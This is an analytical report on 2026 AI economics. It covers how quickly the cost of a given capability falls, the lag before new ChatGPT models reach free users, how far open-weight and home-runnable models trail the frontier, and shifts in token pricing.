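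The rest is division. The team assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which makes hardware a factor of 1.43. Dividing the open-weight decline by 1.43 leaves the share due to algorithms, a broad category that covers everything from better training data to distillation. Dividing the decline for all models by the decline for open ones gives a rough figure for competition. (The team uses closed models for the top of that last fraction, but its tables give the rate for all models.)

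| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The three factors multiply to the total. The algorithms factor is about 3 on both tests, the largest of the three each time. The competition factor is much less certain, because the intervals for open models and for all models overlap widely. The hardware factor may be slightly too high. The team relies on Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithms factor to about 3.5.

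In their earlier token-price analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for open models fell by a factor of about 3 to 12 a year, depending on the method. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so users of reasoning models, whose bills are mostly for output, benefited less.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the GPQA estimate for algorithms, 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). The paper examines whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips or staff. That depends partly on how fast the research output of a fixed amount of computing grows, which is close to what the MIT team measured.

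Tadepalli thinks the MIT figure measures the right quantity, but imperfectly, because it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. Tadepalli therefore averages it with three estimates based on training, giving the MIT figure half the weight, and gets about 2.5 times a year. The acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. It never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

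### Why other estimates are faster

The MIT rates are well below the price declines of 9 to 900 times a year in Epoch AI's 2025 study, and the MIT team gives several reasons. It counted all the tokens in a run, including those of reasoning models. Its fits include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Its data start in April 2024, after the price of matching GPT-4's science score had fallen 75-fold.

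Counting tokens can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have also priced complete runs and found much faster declines. Ruiloba Portilla did so for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a median of 73 times a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-fitting trends was 32,000 times a year, but it dropped to 27 when one score threshold was excluded. The trend for that threshold begins with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was expensive per token and used a great many tokens.

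Coding tests give similar results. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning problems. For each one, a model writes code and gets five attempts to improve it. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year. The halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months depending on how the trend is fitted. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the halving time ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 months over a shorter period.

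These figures also have weaknesses. The WeirdML calculation applies 2025 prices to older models, which probably matters little for closed models, whose prices seldom change, but could matter for open ones. The fitted rate is also faster than some of the individual price drops. For example, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task, and two years later Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, matched its result for 0.14 cents, a 430-fold drop, or about 20-fold a year.

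The estimates probably differ mainly because the methods start measuring from different points. The faster estimates begin with the first model to reach a score, usually an expensive one, and track how the cost of reaching that score falls. The MIT equation averages over models at every level of ability, including levels that were cheap throughout. The faster estimates are the better guide for someone waiting for a new capability to get cheaper, and the MIT team's 31-fold rate for its top band falls among them. A company whose work already runs well on a cheap model should expect a rate closer to the lowest band's 1.7-fold.

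## How new models reached free ChatGPT users, 2023 to 2026

Free ChatGPT users don't pay per token. OpenAI chooses which model they use, so falling costs reach them only when the company changes that model or loosens a limit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) cover the app from December 2022 onwards and give dates for most of these changes.

Free ChatGPT users waited 14 months for a model of the GPT-4 generation, but since August 2025 they have waited at most five weeks for a new one. This access lag counts any model that carries the generation's name, regardless of size, and since August 2026 the free model has been the smallest in its family. The free model is probably about five months behind in ability, though that figure is very uncertain.

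### Access lag, release by release

| Generation | Paying users first got | Free users first got | Access lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 426 days |
| First reasoning models | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 141 days |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini, 18 March 2026 | 13 days |
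| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 August 2026 | 28 days |
| GPT-6 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, 8 October 2026 | 35 days |

Most of the dates come from the release notes and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which covers only models. Neither log lists the paid launches of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that follows AI products, reproduces OpenAI's 23 April post about GPT-5.5. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology site, dates the general release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July, after a limited preview.

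The lag fell to zero in 2025, stood at about two weeks in the spring of 2026 and then grew to four and five weeks. Seven releases are too few to call that a trend, especially because OpenAI decides what counts as a new generation.

The GPT-6 lag is 35 days, 16 days or one day, depending on the starting date. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra would go to selected organizations on 3 September and to subscribers "over the coming days", so subscribers' head start was a little under 35 days. OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its agent products on 22 September. Subscribers got GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats only on 7 October, and free users got Luna on 8 October.

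The GPT-5.6 figure also needs a caveat. On launch day in July, Android Authority reported that free users could try GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-sized model. Ordinary free chats ran on GPT-5.5 Instant until August, so the report probably refers to one of the agent products, which free users can use in small amounts.

### GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI had little computing to spare when it launched GPT-4. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told NPR that the company started selling subscriptions to keep the site usable amid high demand. Even subscribers could send only 40 GPT-4 messages every three hours in July 2023, after OpenAI had doubled the limit. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-4o, cost a fifth as much per token as the original GPT-4. The company gave it to free users on the day it came out, though subscribers could send up to five times as many messages.

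The 14-month wait applied to ChatGPT's free tier, but GPT-4 was available free much sooner through Microsoft's Bing chatbot. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft disclosed that Bing had already been running an early version for five weeks. Bing had a waiting list then, but Microsoft dropped it in early May 2023, so anyone willing to use Bing and accept its limits on conversation length could use GPT-4 within about seven weeks of its launch.

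Reasoning models followed a similar pattern. Subscribers got o1-preview in September 2024, limited to 30 messages a week. OpenAI released the finished version, o1, in December. In January 2025 free users got o3-mini, a small model whose results OpenAI described as on par with o1's, so they waited less than two months for that level of ability. When o3-mini came out, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model of similar strength, had already been free in the Chinese company's chatbot for eleven days.

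### Four months of near parity

GPT-5 brought the free and paid products closer together than at any time before or since. OpenAI made it the default for everyone with an account on 7 August 2025. The app passed easy questions to a quick model and harder ones to GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time. Free users had tighter limits, but some of their hard questions went to the same reasoning model that subscribers used, and they didn't have to know that it existed. (People who weren't signed in got the quick version of GPT-5 eleven weeks later.)

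OpenAI ended the automatic switching for free users on 11 December 2025, saying it wanted to "maximize choice". Free users could still pick a "Thinking" option from a menu, but few probably did, since users had largely ignored ChatGPT's earlier menu of models, according to The Decoder. On 18 March 2026, that option switched to GPT-5.4 mini, while subscribers had the full GPT-5.4 Thinking. From then on, free users could not use OpenAI's strongest reasoning models in ordinary chats.

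Free and paying users still got quick answers from the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default for both on 5 May 2026. In August, OpenAI moved subscribers to GPT-5.6 Sol for both quick and slow answers and gave free users GPT-5.6 Luna. Free users and subscribers now get answers to the same simple question from different models by default, for the first time since GPT-4o came out.

List prices give a crude idea of the gap. At launch, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Sol cost, according to ndurner's blog post *GPT 5.6 release*. OpenAI later cut Luna's price. In the GPT-6 generation, Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol and a hundredth as much as Astra, which customers can use in their chats on Pro plans, starting at $100 a month. Luna is clearly a different product from Sol, though the price ratio doesn't measure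 how much worse it is.

### How far behind Luna is

The best way to measure Luna's capability lag would be to compare its score with older models' scores on a broad index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI's remarks about its own models allow only a cruder estimate.

In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous flagship. Terra is one size below Sol, so dropping one size was roughly equivalent to going back one generation. If the same holds for Luna, the next size down, it would be about as good as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which subscribers got in March 2026, five months before free users got Luna. By the same estimate, GPT-6 Luna, two sizes below Astra, would be about as good as GPT-5.5, a lag of five and a half months.

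The rule rests on a single comparison, in which OpenAI didn't define "competitive". The table shows how the lag changes if Luna is better or worse than the rule implies.

| If Luna is about as good as | Subscribers got that model on | Lag for GPT-5.6 Luna | Lag for GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | ruled out | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 3.5 months | 5.5 months |
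| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 months | 7 months |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 December 2025 | 8 months | 10 months |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 7 August 2025 | 12 months | 14 months |

GPT-5.6 Luna appears to lag by at least three and a half months. OpenAI compared the larger Terra with GPT-5.5, and ndurner reads the model's safety documentation as showing that both Terra and Luna invent facts more often than GPT-5.5. The maximum lag is harder to set. GPT-6 Luna could also be further behind than the rule implies, because the price gap between Luna and the larger models has widened.

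The answer also depends on the task and on how people use the model. Reasoning helps small models a lot on hard problems, as the Qwen-4B experiment showed, so a free user who never turns it on is further behind than one who does. The estimate counts only OpenAI's models, so the lag behind the whole frontier is longer if another company reached the same level earlier.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the access lag shrank by a factor of 15, from 426 days to 28, but the capability lag probably shrank by only a factor of three, from 14 months to about five. The capability lag is longer now than it was in the autumn of 2025, when free users' harder questions could still go to GPT-5 Thinking.

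### The Decoder's criticism and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (6 August 2026), presented Luna as an expansion of free access, but The Decoder wrote in the headline of *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that the company "restricts free users to its weakest model".

OpenAI objected to the news site, pointing out that Luna, though the smallest GPT-5.6 model, was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, and that free users' capabilities had only grown. The article's author accepted this and changed the text, but kept the main point that free users no longer get any of OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The author found the difference in quality "hard to miss" in the site's own tests, and thought many people don't know about it because they assume all versions of ChatGPT are the same.

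OpenAI is right about the change from July to August. In its internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. On this test, moving from the old free model to Luna brought most of the gain that a subscriber got from Sol. OpenAI did not publish the error rates, so how often Luna and Sol still make errors is unknown.

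Frequent users gained the most. In the spring, free users could send ten messages in five hours before the app switched them to a weaker model. Someone who sent forty messages in an afternoon got the weaker model for most of them and now gets Luna for all of them.

The Decoder is right about the distance from the frontier. OpenAI's test checks factual detail, and a test of difficult analysis would probably show a larger gap between Luna and Sol. The Think button gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a stronger model, so it doesn't close that gap. To illustrate the danger, The Decoder cites a data analysis that an earlier Instant model got completely wrong and the larger reasoning model did not. That example is stronger evidence about small, quick models in general than about Luna.

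But free users lost the full reasoning models in March, so the August headline was wrong about which event caused the loss. The author concedes that the loss "isn't new". OpenAI's claim of steady growth also depends on the starting point. Compared with autumn 2025, free users have gained only if Luna with extra thinking time beats GPT-5 Thinking. It probably does, if the size rule is roughly correct. If it only matches GPT-5 Thinking, the best answers free users can get have not improved in a year, while the best answers subscribers can get have.

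### Unlimited text, with limits on almost everything else

Before August, the main difference people noticed between the plans was the number of messages. According to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), the June NPR story, the free plan allowed ten messages in five hours, while Plus, at $20 a month, allowed up to 1,280 a day. One user described running out of messages in the middle of a task. In the week of 10 August, OpenAI removed the cap on text chats for the free plan and the $8 Go plan, except for measures against abuse.

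Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free tier as it stood in August, lists what OpenAI still limits: file and image uploads, image creation, voice, Deep Research (which writes long reports from many web pages), Codex, and Work, an agent for longer office tasks. Free accounts can store 500 megabytes of files and have less memory of past conversations. Using the Think button doesn't count against a separate limit unless the question also involves files or tools. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact limits.

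Some features took much longer to become free than new models did.

| Feature | Paying users | Free users | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversations | 25 September 2023 | 21 November 2023 | 2 months |
| Images from DALL·E 3 | 16 October 2023 | 8 August 2024, two a day | 10 months |
| Projects, which group chats and files | 13 December 2024 | 3 September 2025, five files each | 9 months |
| Scheduled tasks | 14 January 2025 | 25 August 2026, three at a time | 19 months |
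| Connected bank accounts (US) | 15 May 2026 | 2 October 2026 | 4.5 months |

(The last row starts with the Pro plan; Plus subscribers got the feature in late June.)

Free users waited longest for scheduled tasks, which come closest of the five to letting an agent work alone. A free user's task can run at most once a day, while a subscriber's can run every hour and can also start when an email arrives. OpenAI launched Work on the web and on phones in July for paying customers only, and as of August free users could reach it only through the desktop app. Agents cost much more to serve than chat, so a low price for chat doesn't mean that agents are cheap too.

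The newest agents may remain available only to paying users. Turley said OpenAI would probably always offer a free ChatGPT, but didn't promise a free version of its eventual successor, a personal assistant that works while the user is away. Three months after that interview, on 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and continue tasks between conversations. Individuals can get them only with a Pro plan. Free users therefore wait about a month for new chat models, and their wait for this kind of agent is open-ended.

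### Who pays for free use

OpenAI said in August that a billion people use ChatGPT every week. NPR put the number of subscribers at about 50 million in June, so roughly 5% of users pay. Turley thinks that number could quadruple but expects subscribers to remain a minority.

A rough calculation shows why the free model is small. Suppose a free user sends 300 messages a month, each with 1,000 input tokens (the question and some earlier conversation) and a 400-token answer. At list prices, that user would cost 9 cents a month with GPT-6 Luna, $1.80 with GPT-6 Sol and $9 with GPT-6 Astra. For 950 million people, the monthly total would be about $86 million with Luna, $1.7 billion with Sol and $8.6 billion with Astra. OpenAI's own costs should be below its list prices, and real usage varies widely, but the cost ratios between the models would still be large. For what it costs to offer Luna without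 a message limit, a company could offer only a small number of Sol messages per user.

Advertising pays for some of this. When OpenAI began selling the Go plan worldwide in January 2026, it said it would test ads on the Free and Go plans to support lower prices (TestingCatalog, 2026). The test started in the United States on 9 February, then expanded to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and the United Kingdom in June. The $20 Plus plan and more expensive plans have no ads.

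The ads appear in a "sponsored" section below the answer and usually relate to the conversation, so a question about Caesar salad might bring up an ad for salad dressing. OpenAI also uses past chats and memories to choose ads if the user allows personalization. It says that advertising doesn't influence the answers and that advertisers see only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks. During the US test, it kept ads out of chats about health, mental health and politics, and away from users it believed to be under 18. OpenAI also trains future models on free users' chats unless they opt out.

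Advertising suits unlimited chat, since every additional message is another chance to show an ad. This worries Jeff Hancock, who heads Stanford's Tech and Impact Policy Center. He told NPR that ads reward companies for keeping people on the screen, which people already dislike about social media. Ads suit agents badly because an assistant that works in the background gives its user less to look at, so advertising may pay for free chat without ever paying for free agents.

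### Free tiers at other companies

Other companies have divided free and paid use differently. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, free users got the mid-sized Sonnet 4, while the larger Opus 4 was for subscribers. Google put its flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, into the free Gemini app on launch day in November 2025 and charged for higher usage limits. DeepSeek gave everyone R1 for free. Free tiers change quickly, but these 2025 launches show that companies can give free users more than their smallest model. They also show that someone who moves between free apps can get new capabilities sooner than someone who uses only ChatGPT.

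## How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models are another way around the limits of ChatGPT's free tier. In early December 2026, the best of them was about three months behind the best closed model on a broad index of benchmarks. On tests whose questions developers can't see, and on long or unfamiliar tasks, the gap is roughly six to ten months. The best open models are far too large for a home computer, and those that fit on a gaming PC trail the frontier by up to a year.

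### How to measure the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first date on which a closed model on public sale reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release.

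The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. On 3 December Kimi still led the open models, and its lag had grown to 93 days. So the lag on release day is always lower than the average over the following months, even for the same models.

The lag also depends on which release date is used for the open model. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so developers willing to pay Moonshot to use it waited only 52 days.

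Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Ergo was therefore 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. Earlier flagships trailed by less at release. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

### Epoch AI's averages

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. It later switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and in October 2025 it estimated that the average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag sometimes vanished. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and the gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

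In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier three-month average, which was taken over levels of capability rather than over days, so the increase is weak evidence that the gap grew.

Both estimates also count a statistical tie as catching up. For the newer one, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of those samples, they counted them as tied. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

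The 8-point gap also looks like more than a four-month lag. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other. The tie rule explains part of the mismatch. The six-month figure is probably a better guide to when an open model will really replace a closed one.

### One open model, four different lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and at least three groups compared it with older closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, combines four tests of coding, web research and office work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI),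 tests hacking skills with 70 short tasks and a set of attacks on simulated computer networks. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
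| Coding, research and office work (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

The lag doubles from the top row to the bottom even though the model is the same. The longer lags come from tests in which a model has to carry out a long task by itself. AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. The researchers also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

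The same thing happened with the first reasoning models. Raschka counts 130 days from OpenAI's release of o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1. But on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below OpenAI's model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

### Public and private tests

In the spring of 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks, whose questions are published, and eight private ones, whose questions are kept secret. They set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

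The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. They can do this without cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. The model then improves faster at those tasks than at others. Large closed developers do this too, but they also have many business customers whose use shows them where a model fails.

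But testing problems may make open models look further behind on private benchmarks than they are. To keep secret questions away from a model's developer, testers often run open models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of these benchmarks, which could have helped its models cross the thresholds early.

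Distillation, or training on another model's answers, probably contributes to the pattern. Developers of open models can start collecting a closed model's answers the day it goes on sale, which helps explain why open models catch up in months. But a model trained this way learns most about the questions its developer asked, which would help explain the brittleness Epoch AI has noticed in heavily distilled models.

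The gap tends to be larger on unfamiliar tasks. The newsletter Interconnects reports that open models were very far behind on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It also reports that in daily use they handle long documents less well, and that coding agents running on them have to start afresh more often than Claude or OpenAI's Codex. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a task few developers would have trained for.

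Benchmarks chosen by a model's own developer are weaker evidence. Moonshot published 35 results when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which puts it ahead of the first, about level with the second and behind the third. K3 scored above Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, yet Cloutier and colleagues write that their staff still prefer Fable for everyday work. They attribute some of that preference to Anthropic's better software around the model, and much of the rest to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work.

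### Cybersecurity

Governments and companies have measured the gap most carefully in hacking, because an open model's safeguards are easy to remove and its developer can't recall it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open model in October 2026 and scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

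AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail by 4 to 7 months overlaps with that. It had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap narrowed. AISI did little to optimize the open models' performance, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are. It also warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

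*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but their five-month figure is close to the independent estimates. The finding doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is as good at building these attacks as Mythos Preview, so the lag to full equality could be longer.

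### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think open models catch up about twice as fast in each era of AI as in the one before. They measure the time from an era's first important closed model to the first open model that matched it. Open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but they matched o1-preview in 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

The trend is fragile because it rests on three data points, and the last one depends on which model is counted as the start of the era. Opus 4.5 was weaker than GPT-5.2 on the SemiAnalysis tests, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to 6 rather than halving.

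The trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also depends on the starting date. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was between two and three and a half months by June 2026, so a chart that starts at the peak shows rapid catching up. But DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, and R1 was only about four months behind. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

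In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and reached zero on about 3 December 2026. That happens to be the day on which Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. (The company made the forecast partly in jest, and Raschka used a related index.)

Open models probably caught up a good deal between 2023 and early 2025 and have since stayed a few months behind, with the gap narrowest just after a strong open release and widest just before the next one. In the mechanism Cloutier and colleagues describe, a closed developer finds a new technique and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. Every estimate leaves out closed models that nobody outside the developer can buy, so the real gap is longer if those are much stronger than the public ones.

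### What fits on a home computer

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at about four bits per parameter, it would take up some 1,600 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi would take more than fifty of them, and in practice it needs a data centre. The model Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would still need nineteen cards.

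In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how far behind a person would be who used only models that fit on one such card, which then cost under $2,500. The researchers added up what has to fit in the card's memory:

memory needed = parameters + working memory for the conversation + overhead

A model with 40 billion parameters needs roughly 22 gigabytes of memory for the parameters, 7 for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 for overhead, a total of 31, so 40 billion is about the limit. The lag is how far a trend fitted to the scores of the best small models at each date runs behind the trend for the best models of any size.

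| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarized the lag as 6 to 12 months. The lag is longest when measured by users' votes, the only measure here without an answer key, as one would expect if developers tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But the small models' vote ratings were rising faster than the frontier's, at about 125 points a year compared with 80.

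The 40-billion-parameter limit can be too high for reasoning models. They can generate 20,000 tokens for one answer, which raises the working memory to about 16 gigabytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, unless the software compresses that memory.

Newer results point to a similar lag. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. It scored 144.9 on the ECI in Epoch AI's May table. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had beaten that score in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. A copy run at home would probably do slightly worse, because its owner would have to quantize it to fit the card. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is also small enough for the card, but the table has no ECI score for it.

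For ordinary users, a comparison with GPT-4o may be more useful than one with the best closed models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT until GPT-5 replaced it, scored 129.4. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored more than 15 points higher, a difference nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By this measure, a gaming PC in early 2026 could run a far more capable model than the one most people had used in ChatGPT a year earlier.

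### Phones

Phones have much less memory than gaming cards, so they need even smaller models. The scores Epoch AI collected for its graphics-card study include some models of about the right size for phones. The memory column assumes roughly four bits per parameter, as the study does.

| Model | Release | Memory for parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | not public | 49% | 74% |
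| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 4.4 GB | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | 17 GB | 71% | 81% |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 2.3 GB | 61% | 52% |

DeepSeek made the second model by training a small Qwen model on the reasoning of its large R1. About a year after GPT-4o, it equaled GPT-4o on the knowledge test and beat it in science. It would fit on an ordinary laptop, and on a phone with plenty of memory. Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, would fit more easily. It beat GPT-4o in science but scored 22 points lower on the knowledge test. Reasoning can make up for some of a small model's limits, but a model with 4 billion parameters has less room for facts. An assistant on a phone can look things up on the web, but it then needs a connection and loses some of the privacy that makes a local model attractive.

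Small models also take a long time to reach their scores. On a phone that generates 20 tokens a second, the 8,728 tokens that Qwen-4B averaged with reasoning would take more than seven minutes. Without reasoning, the model would answer in under two minutes but be wrong far more often. A model on a phone can therefore match the GPT-4o of 2024 on some tests but be far less pleasant to use.

### How open models reach people who never download one

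Most people will use open models through a company that runs them. An app developer can rent a model from a hosting firm by the token or run it on its own servers, and the app's users may never learn which model they are using. Fireworks, a hosting firm, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API handled in late March.

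AISI's researchers note that a company building on an open model can adapt it, keep its data private and rely on the model not changing, because no supplier can withdraw it. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) argues that the option to switch to an open model also limits what closed developers can charge, even if few customers ever run one themselves. But most open models never find many users, and Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated" in the most successful few.

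The best open model isn't cheap to rent, either. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. Serving the free user imagined earlier with Kimi would cost $1.80 a month, before any hidden reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash, rented from a host, would cost about 7 cents a month, slightly less than GPT-6 Luna. An app funded by advertising or a small subscription is therefore much more likely to use a model like V4 Flash, and its users will be further behind the frontier than Kimi, which trails by three months.

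## The rise and fall of token prices in 2026

GPT-6 Luna now costs about as much to use as a rented copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, went on sale in July at $1 per million input tokens, seven times DeepSeek's price. OpenAI cut that price by 80% three weeks later, on 30 July. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their main models much cheaper to run, after a spring in which customers had been paying more.

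### The spring rise

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. That was double the price of GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, according to devtake's *OpenAI shipped GPT-5.5 seven weeks after 5.4*.

Computing capacity was scarce at the time. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) describes delays in building data centers and reports that Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans through OpenClaw, a popular agent tool, and charged them by the token instead. An agent can use far more computing in a day than a person typing questions, and a fixed monthly fee doesn't cover the difference. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that the company was treating capacity as a resource to manage.

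Meanwhile, many employers were urging their staff to use as much AI as possible, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and then capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

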